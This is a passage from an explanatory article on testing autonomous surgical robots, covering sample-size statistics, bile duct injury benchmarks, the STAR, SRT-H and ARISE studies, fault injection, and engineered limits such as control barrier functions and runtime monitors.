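
(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

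The gallbladder robot in *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) succeeded on eight organs out of eight. With *n* = 8, the upper limit on its failure rate is 31 percent. A robot that fails one time in ten would complete eight in a row 43 percent of the time. But the result makes it very unlikely that the robot fails half the time, which is useful to know early in research.

The calculation applies to one fixed version of the system. If developers retrain the network after operation 400, the first 400 operations don't count toward the total for the new version. Developers also have to choose *n* in advance or follow a sequential plan that allows for repeated looks at the data, because a team that keeps operating until it has a good run to report will usually get one.

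### A worked example: bile duct injury

For a robot that removes gallbladders, the obvious benchmark is how often surgeons injure the bile duct. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues (2025) counted injuries that needed a major repair within a year among older Americans insured by Medicare. The rate after conventional keyhole surgery was 0.23 percent overall, ranging from 0.15 percent in low-risk patients to 0.33 percent in high-risk ones. Wong and colleagues found severe injuries within 30 days in 0.2 percent of patients across 57 countries. A benchmark of 0.3 percent is realistic for fairly high-risk patients and a little lenient for average ones.

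The robot must complete 998 operations in a row without an injury to show with 95 percent confidence that its injury rate is below the 0.3 percent benchmark. Even a robot with a true rate of 0.15 percent, half the benchmark, would pass this test only 22 percent of the time. Allowing one injury raises the requirement to about 1,580 operations, and the same robot would then pass about 32 percent of the time. An injury that ends a small trial therefore does not show that the robot is worse than surgeons.

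Showing that the robot halves the injury rate takes a comparison with surgeons. For rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of patients in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference where none exists to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a drop in the injury rate from 0.3 to 0.15 percent takes about 15,700 patients per group. Even with that many patients, the comparison would depend on only about 47 injuries in one group and 24 in the other.

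These numbers depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Mullens and colleagues found an injury rate of 0.72 percent when surgeons used teleoperated robots, three times the conventional rate. Inexperience may explain part of the gap. According to *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, surgeons would need 300 to 450 robotic operations to match conventional injury rates, and 87 percent of those in the study had done fewer than ten. The review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* cites rates of 0.0 to 0.1 percent in recent series by experienced operators.

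| Benchmark | Injury rate | Injury-free operations needed to show a lower rate | Patients per group needed to show a halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robots, Medicare patients | 0.72% | 415 | 6,500 |
| Conventional keyhole surgery, high-risk patients | 0.33% | 910 | 14,200 |
| Round figure used above | 0.3% | 1,000 | 15,700 |
| Conventional keyhole surgery, all patients | 0.23% | 1,300 | 20,400 |
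| Conventional keyhole surgery, low-risk patients | 0.15% | 2,000 | 31,400 |
| Experienced robotic surgeons, upper figure | 0.1% | 3,000 | 47,100 |

The fair benchmark is the operation the patient would otherwise have had. If a company instead chose the easiest row, it could truthfully claim that its robot has a lower injury rate than robotic surgery. But with an injury rate of 0.5 percent, the robot would injure about twice as many patients as conventional keyhole surgery.

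Widening the definition of failure reduces the number of patients a trial needs. Wong and colleagues also recorded bile leaks of the mildest grade in 1.3 percent of patients. Counting these together with severe injuries gives a failure rate of about 1.5 percent, and a trial could detect a halving of that rate with about 3,100 patients per group. But most of the failures counted would be mild leaks, so a robot that prevented many of them could have a lower overall failure rate even if it caused a few more severe injuries.

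### Which operations count

A thousand operations support a claim only about patients like those in the trial. Suppose a robot is exactly as safe as a surgeon and its developers test it only on low-risk patients. Based on the figures from Mullens and colleagues, its injury rate would be about 0.15 percent. Compared with a benchmark of 0.3 percent, the robot would seem to halve the risk, but the difference would come entirely from the choice of patients.

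Phantom audits show how much performance can vary within one technology. *Trends and Challenges* covers 402 tests at 57 proton therapy centres. Proton therapy treats tumours with protons instead of X-rays. The pass rate was 97 percent for the brain phantom, 63 percent for the lung and 57 percent for the liver, even though the auditors allowed larger errors in the liver than in the brain. A centre that had tested only the brain phantom would have had little basis for treating livers.

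The trial has to sample the whole operating domain, including difficult cases. If only 50 of 1,000 injury-free operations involved a badly inflamed gallbladder, the upper confidence limit on the injury rate is 5.8 percent for those patients, compared with 0.3 percent for all 1,000. The developers can then recruit more such patients or exclude them from the operating domain, which is honest as long as hospitals don't use the robot on them.

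The formula also assumes independent trials, and repeated actions in one animal are not independent. If a robot places 100 good stitches in one pig, they share the same tissue, lighting, camera position and registration. The stitches provide a lot of evidence about that pig, but they count as only one observation when estimating the proportion of pigs in which the robot would have trouble. With *n* = 1, the formula gives an upper limit of 95 percent for that proportion.

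Testing on several animals helps, but by less than the total number of stitches suggests. A common correction divides that total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of stitches per animal and *ρ* measures how alike results within one animal are, from 0 to 1. If a robot places 20 perfect stitches in each of ten pigs and *ρ* is 0.2, the 200 stitches count as about 42 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1.5 percent to about 7 percent. An assessor can't estimate *ρ* from a test with no failures, so a cautious one would try several values.

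Reinke and colleagues measured the same effect in surgical video, where thousands of frames can come from one patient. Confidence intervals that accounted for this were about twice as wide for outlining instruments and up to 13 times as wide for recognising surgical actions. They advise reporting uncertainty only at the level where cases are independent, usually the patient.

### Failure rates too low to test

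The number of operations needed rises in inverse proportion to the target failure rate, so below some rate no feasible test is long enough. Butler and Finelli made the classic argument for this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), with flight control as a main example. A common requirement for such software was a failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or an average of ten billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the first failure would take about 1.1 million years on average, and with 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years.

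Steady progress in fixing bugs does not let developers avoid long testing, because each remaining bug shows up more rarely than the last. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98 percent of inputs after one repair and on 0.08 percent after six. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. For a learned system, even the trend is doubtful, because retraining can bring back old errors.

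Redundancy does not shorten the testing. Suppose three teams write separate programs, each of which fails once in a million runs, and the system follows the majority. If the programs fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli object that independence is an untested claim. Programmers make similar mistakes on the same hard inputs, and in an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program, simultaneous failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. A tester would therefore have to count simultaneous failures directly to show that they are rare enough, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

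The objection applies at least as strongly to two neural networks trained on the same surgical videos. A clipping network and a separate checking network might each miss a dangerous case once in a thousand operations. If their errors were independent, both would miss it once in a million operations, but if the same unusual anatomy confuses both, the rate could be close to once in a thousand.

Critics can reply that not all software needs to be this reliable. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. Ashmore also argues that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's argument, which concerns failure rates below about one in ten million per hour.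 Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, also finds that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

Testing is practical for bile duct injury. A rate of 0.3 percent per operation is high by aviation standards, and a thousand operations is expensive but feasible. By contrast, if the public would tolerate only one massive radiation overdose per million treatments, demonstrating that rate would take three million treatments without an overdose. A hundred machines that each gave a thousand treatments a year would need 30 years, and the manufacturer would have changed the software long before then. Evidence that overdoses are that rare therefore has to come mainly from how the machine is built, such as a hard limit on the dose, with testing to confirm that the limit works.

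### What simulation can add

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that make decisions slowly but can be tested quickly. If a program handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets their one-in-a-billion requirement. They warn that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. A simulator avoids that problem because its programmers know which simulated duct is which.

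Simulation is most useful for rare conditions. Suppose 1 percent of patients have an unusual duct that might cause the robot to make a mistake. A trial of 1,000 patients would include about ten of them, and if all ten operations went well, the upper limit on the injury rate for this group would still be 26 percent. This cause alone could then injure up to 0.26 percent of all patients, nearly the whole benchmark. Three thousand simulated operations on unusual ducts with no failure would lower the limit to 0.1 percent for the group and to 0.001 percent for its contribution to the overall rate.

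That calculation holds only if simulated ducts behave like real ones. The 1 percent has to come from real patients, and the simulated failure rate doesn't account for conditions the programmers never thought of. If the simulator leaves out bleeding, three million simulated operations without a failure don't show how the robot performs when blood covers its camera. Developers can check a simulator by using it to predict how often the robot will fail in particular physical tests and then running those tests, including some in which they expect the robot to fail.

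## Testing on the bench and in animals

Developers usually test a surgical robot first on phantoms (artificial models of organs or tissue), then ex vivo on organs removed from dead animals, and finally in vivo on living animals. A phantom bowel does not bleed, and a removed organ has real tissue but no circulation. A living pig breathes, bleeds and swells while the robot works.

Bench and animal experiments rarely include more than a few dozen animals or organs, and often include fewer than ten, so the reported success rate means little by itself. A reader can learn more from what people did during the test, what the team asked the comparison surgeons to do, and which cases the team left out.

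### How STAR stitches bowel

STAR, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, sews two cut ends of bowel together. *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that works through small openings in the abdomen. One robotic arm holds a motorised suturing tool and another holds a camera. A surgeon first cuts the bowel, hangs the two ends from the abdominal wall with threads, and places fluorescent markers on the corners of the tissue. The camera tracks the markers in near-infrared light, which shows them even through blood.

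Breathing moves the bowel, so STAR works in the pauses between breaths. A neural network detects whether the tissue has stopped moving from the last two seconds of marker movement. If it has, the camera projects patterns of light onto the bowel to measure its shape, and the software plans stitches 3 mm apart. The software also predicts where the tool would collide with tissue and discards unusable plans. The operator then chooses between evenly spaced stitches, with or without extra ones at the corners.

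Once the operator approves a plan, the robot moves to the first point, waits for the next pause and fires the needle. A human assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls the stitch tight and takes a new image. If a marker has moved more than 3 mm, STAR suggests a new plan. The operator watches for missed stitches, uses a screen to adjust the tool's position, and repeats them. In terms of the four functions, the machine generates the plans, a person selects one, the machine executes it, and both monitor the result.

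### STAR on phantoms

Saeidi and colleagues first tested STAR on phantom bowels that moved by 3 mm, 14 times a minute, to imitate breathing. They also shifted each bowel three times during stitching. Four surgeons sewed the same kind of phantom both by hand with keyhole instruments and with a da Vinci robot.

| Measure | STAR | Keyhole surgery by hand | Teleoperated da Vinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phantoms | 5 | 4 | 4 |
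| Needle corrections per stitch | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| Average spacing | 3.05 mm | 2.28 mm | 1.58 mm |
| Standard deviation of spacing | 0.80 mm | 1.04 mm | 0.65 mm |
| Standard deviation as a share of the average | 26% | 45% | 41% |
| Average time | 55 minutes | 51 minutes | 32 minutes |

STAR placed 83 percent of its 118 stitches correctly on the first attempt. The operator corrected the other 20, 12 of which were at corners. These corrections moved the tool 3.1 mm on average, about the planned distance between two stitches.

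Saeidi and colleagues concluded that STAR spaced its stitches more consistently than the surgeons did, but this depends on measuring consistency by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the average. In millimetres, the surgeons using da Vinci varied less than the robot. STAR had a lower coefficient because its stitches were almost twice as far apart as theirs. The team chose this measure because closely spaced stitches naturally vary less, which is reasonable, but a leak depends on the width of the gap. If the spacings roughly follow a bell curve, about one gap in 40 would be wider than 4.7 mm for STAR, 4.4 mm for hand sewing and 2.9 mm for da Vinci.

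The instructions also favoured the robot. STAR's program contained the 3 mm target, while the team told the surgeons to sew with the spacing and consistency they would use in a patient. A surgeon who deliberately puts stitches closer together at a corner looks inconsistent by this measure, even though one of STAR's two plans also spaces them more closely there. Four surgeons with different habits will also vary more as a group than one program. Giving everyone the 3 mm target would have made this a fair test of precision. The team could have compared the quality of the joins by pumping fluid into each one until it leaked.

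The same study includes a small test of software meant to replace the fluorescent markers. The team took 50 frames from a 45-second video of one plastic phantom, trained the network on the odd-numbered frames and tested it on the even-numbered ones. Each test frame therefore came 0.9 seconds after a training frame of the same phantom under the same light. The network found the corners to within about 3 pixels, but the test doesn't show how well it would do on a different bowel.

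### STAR in living pigs

The team then operated on four living pigs with STAR, while a surgeon operated by hand on a fifth as a control. For safety, a person now fine-tuned the robot's starting position and approved each firing of the needle. The robot also moved more slowly and offered fewer plans. Even with this help, its first-attempt success rate fell to 66 percent over 86 stitches.

Saeidi and colleagues give several reasons. The pigs differed in size, which changed where the instruments could enter and what they could reach. The threads holding the bowel pulled on flexible skin, gas escaped from the abdomen, and the tool bent against its port. In some places the bowel had swollen too much to fit in the tool's jaw. The phantoms had simulated breathing and shifting tissue but none of these problems.

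After a week, the team removed the joins and raised the pressure inside each one until it leaked or the pressure reached 1.2 pounds per square inch.

| Pig | Stitches | Right at first attempt | Leak pressure | Weight change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR 1 | 24 | 83% | 0.23 psi | +3.7 kg | 60 min |
| STAR 2 | 17 | 59% | 0.12 psi | +1.9 kg | 56 min |
| STAR 3 | 24 | 54% | held to 1.2 psi | −1.8 kg | 66 min |
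| STAR 4 | 21 | 67% | held to 1.2 psi | −1.7 kg | 67 min |
| Control | 21 | 57% | held to 1.2 psi | +2.0 kg | 26 min |

Two of the robot's four joins leaked far below the test limit of 1.2 psi. Saeidi and colleagues report an average leak pressure of 0.69 psi and conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons at making leak-free joins. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that work alongside clinicians, calls the leak pressures favourable. The individual results don't support either claim. The average is also hard to interpret, because the team stopped at 1.2 psi to preserve the tissue for microscopy, and the joins that held might have withstood much more.

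The results do not show that STAR is worse than a surgeon, either. A single hand-sewn control is uninformative, because it would have an even chance of holding even if half of all hand-sewn joins leaked early. The surgeon's first-attempt rate of 57 percent is also uninformative, since the robot's rate ranged from 54 to 83 percent between pigs.

The measures also gave conflicting results. The join was weak in the pig that needed the fewest corrections and strong in the pig that needed the most. Both pigs with weak joins gained weight, while the other two STAR pigs lost weight. Four animals are too few to rule out a link between first-attempt success and join strength, but the study provides no evidence for one. Stitching accuracy therefore remains an unproven surrogate for a join that holds.

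### SRT-H and the gallbladder

STAR follows rules that engineers wrote and uses neural networks for parts of its perception. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, learned its movements from recordings of people. It runs on a research version of the da Vinci and uses two networks, which Kim and colleagues call the high-level and low-level policies.

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the work, the high-level policy examines the five latest endoscope images every three seconds and chooses the next step, such as placing the second clip on the left tube. It also checks whether the robot has made an error and, if so, chooses a correction in plain words, such as "move the right gripper away from me". The low-level policy takes the step or correction, along with images from the endoscope and wrist cameras, and produces about two seconds of movement. A supervisor can read the high-level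 policy's instructions, which makes SRT-H easier to follow than a single network that outputs only movements, but the instructions do not explain why the robot identified a particular tube as the left one.

*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. A surgical resident trained two research assistants without clinical qualifications, who then recorded the demonstrations. In some, they deliberately started with an instrument in the wrong place and showed how to recover. They practised with clips that could not lock and did not fully close the scissors, so that a single attempt would not use up an organ.

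The robot's part of the operation has 17 tasks. It grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on the left tube and cuts between them, returning to a starting position after each clip and cut. It then does the same on the right tube. SRT-H completed all 17 tasks on each of eight gallbladders it had not seen before, but eight successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31 percent.

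#### Self-correction

According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the planner chose the right next step 97 percent of the time and correctly identified whether a correction was needed 95 percent of the time. It picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70 percent of the time. The planner gives 100 instructions in five minutes, so at 97 percent accuracy about three would name the wrong step. The robot finished every operation anyway, which suggests most of its mistakes were harmless or that it corrected them within a few seconds.

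The ability to recover from errors is a strength, because in an operation with 17 tasks, a robot that gets each task right 96 percent of the time and never recovers from an error would finish only about half its operations. But correction works only before an irreversible action. In one of the videos from Kim and colleagues, the clip applier moves to clip both tubes at once before the planner redirects it to one. If the clip had closed first, a later instruction could not have undone the damage. That run counts toward the success rate the same as one without an error, so an assessor should ask for a separate count of near misses and how close each came to harm.

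#### What people did

Before the robot started, people did the work that required the most judgement. Surgeons removing a gallbladder try to reach the "critical view of safety". Xiang (2026), in *When accuracy hides risk*, lists its three criteria: the surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the area, has separated the lower third of the gallbladder from its bed, and can see two, and only two, structures entering the gallbladder. Hansen and colleagues dissected the training organs to this view by hand. During the tests, people also reloaded the clips and changed the instruments.

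The dissection matters because bile duct injuries usually begin with a mistake about anatomy. *AI for Quality Assurance in the Operating Room* (2026) describes an analysis of 252 such injuries by Way and colleagues, who attributed 97 percent to a visual illusion in which the surgeon mistook the main bile duct for the cystic duct, which should be clipped, and only 3 percent to poor technique. SRT-H's instructions refer to a left and a right tube, which Hansen and colleagues say are typically the cystic duct and the artery. The eight successes show that the robot can clip and cut two tubes that a person has exposed, but they are much weaker evidence that it can recognise a tube it must not cut.

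Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10 percent of organs because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery that crossed the duct or branched. This is sensible when starting to train a network, but it left the robot with no examples of the cases where an assessor would most want to see it stop.

#### Comparisons with a surgeon and between versions

In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments less and did so more smoothly, but took nearly 41 percent longer. The team modified the instruments so that they did not clip or cut, which let the surgeon and the robot perform the same motions on the same organ and controlled for differences in anatomy. Because neither placed any clips, the comparison measured movement and speed but could not show whose clips held better.

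Kim and colleagues also tested versions of SRT-H with one part removed, a method called ablation. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no wrist cameras, a third skipped retraining the planner on corrections, and a fourth replaced the two levels with a single network. The team compared how often each version succeeded, how long it took and how well it recovered, and concluded that the two-level design helps the robot recover from problems.

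The version without wrist cameras may matter most to an assessor. The cameras are too bulky to fit through keyhole ports, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. A robot for patients would need smaller cameras or none. Either change would make it a different system from the one that succeeded eight times, so the team would have to test it again.

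### Learned robots in living animals

Other teams have since tested robots on similar tasks in living animals. In December 2025, Toumai, a robot made by the Chinese company MicroPort MedBot, operated on a live pig's gallbladder and performed 88 percent of the steps correctly at the first attempt. If the operation had 17 steps, as SRT-H's did, about two would have needed another try. A missed grasp delays the operation by a few seconds, but a clip on the wrong duct may not allow a second attempt, so the percentage is useful only with a list of the failed steps.

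Researchers at the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained a robot's control software in a simulator and used it in a live animal without retraining. The robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. The test shows that skills learned in simulation can work in a living body. The university describes performance as stable under different lighting and on tissue of different appearance, but its announcement doesn't give the number of attempts or failures, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

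### Injecting into the retina

Eye surgery is the clearest case of a task that needs more precision than a hand can provide. To inject a gene or cell therapy under the retina, a surgeon must hold a needle tip within tens of micrometres of the retinal surface. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) reports normal hand tremor of 100 to 200 micrometres during such surgery.

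Treating a blocked retinal vein is similarly difficult. The surgeon has to put a needle into a vein about 150 micrometres wide and keep it there for several minutes while a drug dissolves the clot. *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* cites a 2007 series of manual operations in which 46 percent of patients developed a severe form of glaucoma and 23 percent a detached retina. The percentages fit a group of only 13 patients, so they are rough, but rates anywhere near them would be unacceptable.

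Bian, Deng and Li built ARISE, a robot that autonomously injects under the retina and into retinal veins. It combines several camera views into one spatial picture and corrects the views as they drift out of alignment. It also merges readings from several sensors, allowing for each one's range, error and speed. The researchers tested it on phantom eyes, on pig eyes ex vivo and in living animals. It succeeded in all 60 ex vivo injections, 20 each under the retina, into the central retinal vein and into a branch vein, and in all 48 injections in living animals, 16 at each site.

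If the 48 injections were independent, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6 percent. If they came from 16 eyes with three injections each, it would be more cautious to use the limit for 16 eyes, which is 17 percent. In both cases, the evidence is stronger than that from the tests on eight gallbladders.

ARISE reduced positioning errors by 80 percent compared with surgery by hand and by 55 percent compared with teleoperation. If both comparisons used the same set of ARISE injections, an average error of 100 units by hand would correspond to about 44 units with teleoperation and 20 with ARISE. Most of the improvement, about 56 of the 80 units, would then come from having a robot hold the needle while a surgeon controls it, and the other 24 from letting the robot steer autonomously.

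To judge whether the needle is accurate enough, an assessor needs to know its error in micrometres as well as the percentage reduction. An 80 percent cut would reduce an error of 50 micrometres to 10, which is probably good enough for this work, but an error of 500 only to 100, which is still the size of a hand tremor. The error also needs to be measured with an instrument other than the sensors that guided the needle.

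*Deep learning–based autonomous retinal vein cannulation in ex vivo porcine eyes* (Zhang, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2025) describes another autonomous system, in which one robot holds a needle 100 micrometres thick and a second holds a spatula. According to Electronics360, the system entered the vein in 90 percent of still pig eyes and 83 percent of moving ones. Movement may have made the task harder, but reliably detecting a difference of that size would take about 370 eyes in each group. In *A Feasible Workflow for Retinal Vein Cannulation in Ex Vivo Porcine Eyes* (2024), people using robotic assistance succeeded in 10 of 12 eyes, also 83 percent.

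Researchers have tested eye robots on several substitutes for a patient's eye, none of which reproduces it fully. *A Deep Learning-Driven Autonomous System for Retinal Vein Cannulation* (2025) uses chicken embryos, whose veins carry flowing blood, unlike those in a dead pig's eye. But the veins are 300 to 400 micrometres wide, at least twice the width of the human target. Another team mounted pig eyes on human volunteers, so that the eyes moved with a real head. With a robot attached to the volunteer's headpiece, all 21 injections under the retina succeeded, compared with about 64 percent by hand, according to Retina Today. That robot assists a surgeon, but the same setup would work for testing an autonomous robot's response to human movement without risking anyone's sight.

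### What each kind of test adds

Phantoms let a team test different robots and surgeons under identical conditions. They are good for measuring geometric accuracy and finding basic errors cheaply. Wu and colleagues consider phantom or simulation studies sufficient for early comparisons of algorithms but not for claims about patients. STAR's results support this view, since 17 percent of its stitches needed correction in phantoms and 34 percent in pigs.

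Ex vivo organs add natural variation in shape and texture, and tissue that tears. Researchers can also cut them open to inspect the finished work. The number of organs matters more than the number of attempts, and *EndoRSI* (2026), a study of a robotic endoscope, handles this well. Its researchers tested several control programs on six pig windpipes, with seven attempts per program on each, and treated the windpipe as the independent unit and the attempts as repetitions. They ran the experiment on three windpipes, then repeated it on three new ones, this time mixing the order of the programs so that none would always get the freshest tissue. The comparison with people is weaker because it included only one experienced operator and one novice.

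Tests in living animals add breathing, bleeding, swelling and healing, and give a team its first chance to see whether a join holds after a week. According to Wu and colleagues, animal studies can support claims about safe contact with tissue but may miss the burden on hospital staff. Ethical limits also keep the number of animals small, and Saeidi and colleagues cite this as one reason for using a single control pig. A team should therefore run most repetitions on the bench and use animals to check whether the bench results predicted what happens in a living body.

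### Faults to introduce on purpose

A small study in animals will include few rare problems by chance, but a team can create them deliberately. Kim and colleagues stained tissue with red dye to imitate blood, and SRT-H still performed well, although its training had not included this. The test covered only part of the problem of bleeding, because dye mainly changes the colour of a surface, while blood from a cut artery flows, pools over the duct and splashes on the lens.

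Wu and colleagues ask researchers to report how a system responds to poor perception, abnormal force or unexpected movement. For the robots in this section, that could mean the following tests.

| Fault | How to introduce it | Safe response |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | Pump coloured fluid through a vessel and open it near the instruments | Stop before clipping or cutting anything the camera cannot see |
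| Irregular breathing | Change the rate and depth, and add a cough in the middle of a stitch | Wait, or abandon the stitch before the needle enters |
| Swelling | Inject salt water into the bowel wall until it barely fits the tool | Recognise that the jaw has not caught both layers |
| Unusual anatomy | Use organs with crossing or branching vessels, and some with incomplete dissection | Refuse to clip and call the surgeon |

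Testers should increase the strength of each fault in steps until the robot fails, because passing a single mild test shows only that the limit lies somewhere beyond it. For STAR, one fault to test is faster breathing. At 14 breaths a minute, the bowel stays still for 1.14 seconds at the end of each breath, and the needle takes 0.5 seconds to pass through it. If the pause shortens in proportion to the breathing rate, it would last only 0.57 seconds at 28 breaths a minute, leaving almost no margin. A cough could remove the margin at any breathing rate. STAR's phantoms moved at a steady 14 breaths a minute, so those tests could not show how the robot responds to either fault.

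Swelling needs a direct test because it already caused missed stitches in the pigs. Saeidi and colleagues plan to add a sensor that checks whether both layers of bowel are in the jaw before the needle fires. Testing the sensor on artificially swollen bowel on a bench would show how often it is wrong, without using another animal.

The organs that Hansen and colleagues excluded would make a good starting set for testing the gallbladder robot. The team should also include organs with too little dissection. Xiang points out that surgeons often believe they have reached the critical view of safety when video reviews show they have not, and a robot that begins clipping whenever a surgeon presses start would repeat that mistake.

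Someone outside the development team should choose the faults and mix them with normal cases in random order. Testers should count at least three outcomes separately: operations the robot completed correctly, operations it stopped before causing harm, and operations in which it did damage. The normal cases show how often the robot stops unnecessarily. This matters because a robot that stopped on every organ would have a perfect safety record on the unusual ones, but surgeons would soon learn to override it.

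## Building limits and monitors into the machine

The supervising surgeon often can't recognise a danger in time to stop the robot before it causes harm, so engineers build limits into the machine, such as regions the tool must not enter and forces it must not exceed. They can also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the main software as it runs and can override it.

### Forbidden zones and force limits

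The simplest limit on movement is a forbidden zone around a nerve or vessel, which engineers call a virtual fixture. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, point out two weaknesses. The constraint usually switches on abruptly at the boundary, which can cause unintended movements that damage tissue, and there is no mathematical guarantee that the tool will stay out of the zone.

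Which component enforces the limit also matters. *Online 4D Ultrasound-Guided Robotic Tracking Enables 3D Ultrasound Localisation Microscopy* describes a laboratory robot that may move an ultrasound probe at most 50 mm sideways and 5 mm in depth from a central point. The host computer blocks commands outside this box, and the robot's own control unit enforces the same limits, so a bug in the host computer's check can't by itself drive the probe out of the box. But the control unit gets its limits from the host computer, so if someone centres the box in the wrong place, both checks will enforce the wrong boundaries.

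A force limit does not depend on a map of the anatomy. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) cite a maximum of 10 newtons for a robotic ultrasound probe and a relevant range of 2 to 5 newtons for grasping and pulling tissue. They warn that such limits apply only to the task in question. A force limit can stop a blunt instrument from crushing an organ the software has located incorrectly, but it offers little protection against a blade, which can cut open an artery with very little force.

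### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes the tool slow down as it approaches a forbidden zone. If *h* is the distance left to the zone, the condition is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*a* × *h*.

The distance between the tool and the zone may shrink no faster than *a* times its current value, where *a* is a positive constant that the designers choose. With 1 mm left and *a* = 2 per second, the tool may approach at no more than 2 mm per second. The limit falls to 1 mm per second at 0.5 mm and to 0.2 mm per second at 0.1 mm. A tool that starts 1 mm away and always moves as fast as the limit allows would have 0.14 mm left after one second and 0.02 mm after two, and in theory would never reach the zone.

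*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains how to add this condition to an existing controller. At each instant, the software picks the movement that meets the condition and is closest to the one the controller commands. Suppose a neural network commands 5 mm per second towards an artery and 3 mm per second along it, with 1 mm left. The software cuts the speed towards the artery to 2 mm per second and leaves the speed along it unchanged. If a disturbance pushes the tool into the zone, *h* becomes negative and the same condition makes the software move the tool back out.

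Computing speed is no longer much of an obstacle to enforcing safety limits. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a controller that could enforce 168 conditions at once, more than 1,000 times a second. When researchers commanded a robot arm towards its safety limits, the controller kept it from crossing any of them.

The arm also has to follow the corrected command. Many surgical instruments move by cables, which are hard to model accurately. Kim, Iturrate and colleagues therefore use a version that needs no model of the arm, only a motor controller that corrects speed errors at a rate faster than *a*. Raising *a* lets the robot work faster near delicate tissue but requires a quicker motor controller. They tested the method on a simulated robot that cuts around tumours in the digestive tract.

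### When the vessel is not where the software puts it

The guarantee applies to the position the software uses. Suppose the artery is 1 mm closer than the software calculates, perhaps because of a registration error. When the software computes *h* = 1 mm, the tool is already touching the artery, but the condition still lets it advance at 2 mm per second. Half a second later, the tip could be 0.63 mm inside the artery, while the software's log shows 0.37 mm of clearance and no violation.

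Designers can protect against this by widening the zone by the largest error they consider plausible, but a wider zone leaves less room to work. The HEARO robot drills a tunnel 1.8 mm wide through the skull for a hearing implant, passing between the facial nerve and a smaller nerve that carries taste. *Retrospective evaluation of Facial nerve monitoring to prevent nerve damage* (Abari, Matulic and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drill must stay 0.4 mm from the facial nerve and 0.3 mm from the taste nerve, so it needs a gap of 2.5 mm. The gap measures 2.65 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.63 mm. If gap sizes follow a bell curve, about 40 percent of people have too little room. The first trial in patients, *Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation*, found a similar share, with too small a gap in 11 of the 29 people screened.

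### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can also let a complex controller run the robot while a simpler one stands by. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the standard arrangement, called Simplex, which combines a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple controller for dangerous situations, and a runtime monitor that switches between them. In a clipping robot, the simple controller might only withdraw the open instrument along the path it entered by.

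*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes such a system saving a life. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16, which fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the jet was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up. The primary controller in this case was a person, but the same arrangement works with a neural network because the monitor and backup do not depend on how the primary controller reaches its decisions.

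Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the backup. That work gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and they don't need to repeat it when the main controller changes, which is a big advantage when developers retrain a robot's networks. Hobbs and colleagues caution that a backup adds to confidence in the main controller but cannot replace that confidence. The guarantee also depends on a model of the physical system, and tissue that bleeds and stretches is much harder to model than a falling jet.

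The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid it. A surgical tool moving at speed *v* needs a stopping distance of

*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*b*),

where *t* is the delay before braking starts and *b* is the deceleration. At 20 mm per second, with a delay of 0.02 seconds and a deceleration of 500 mm per second squared, the tool travels 0.8 mm before it stops. A monitor that waits until 0.5 mm is left acts too late.

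### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

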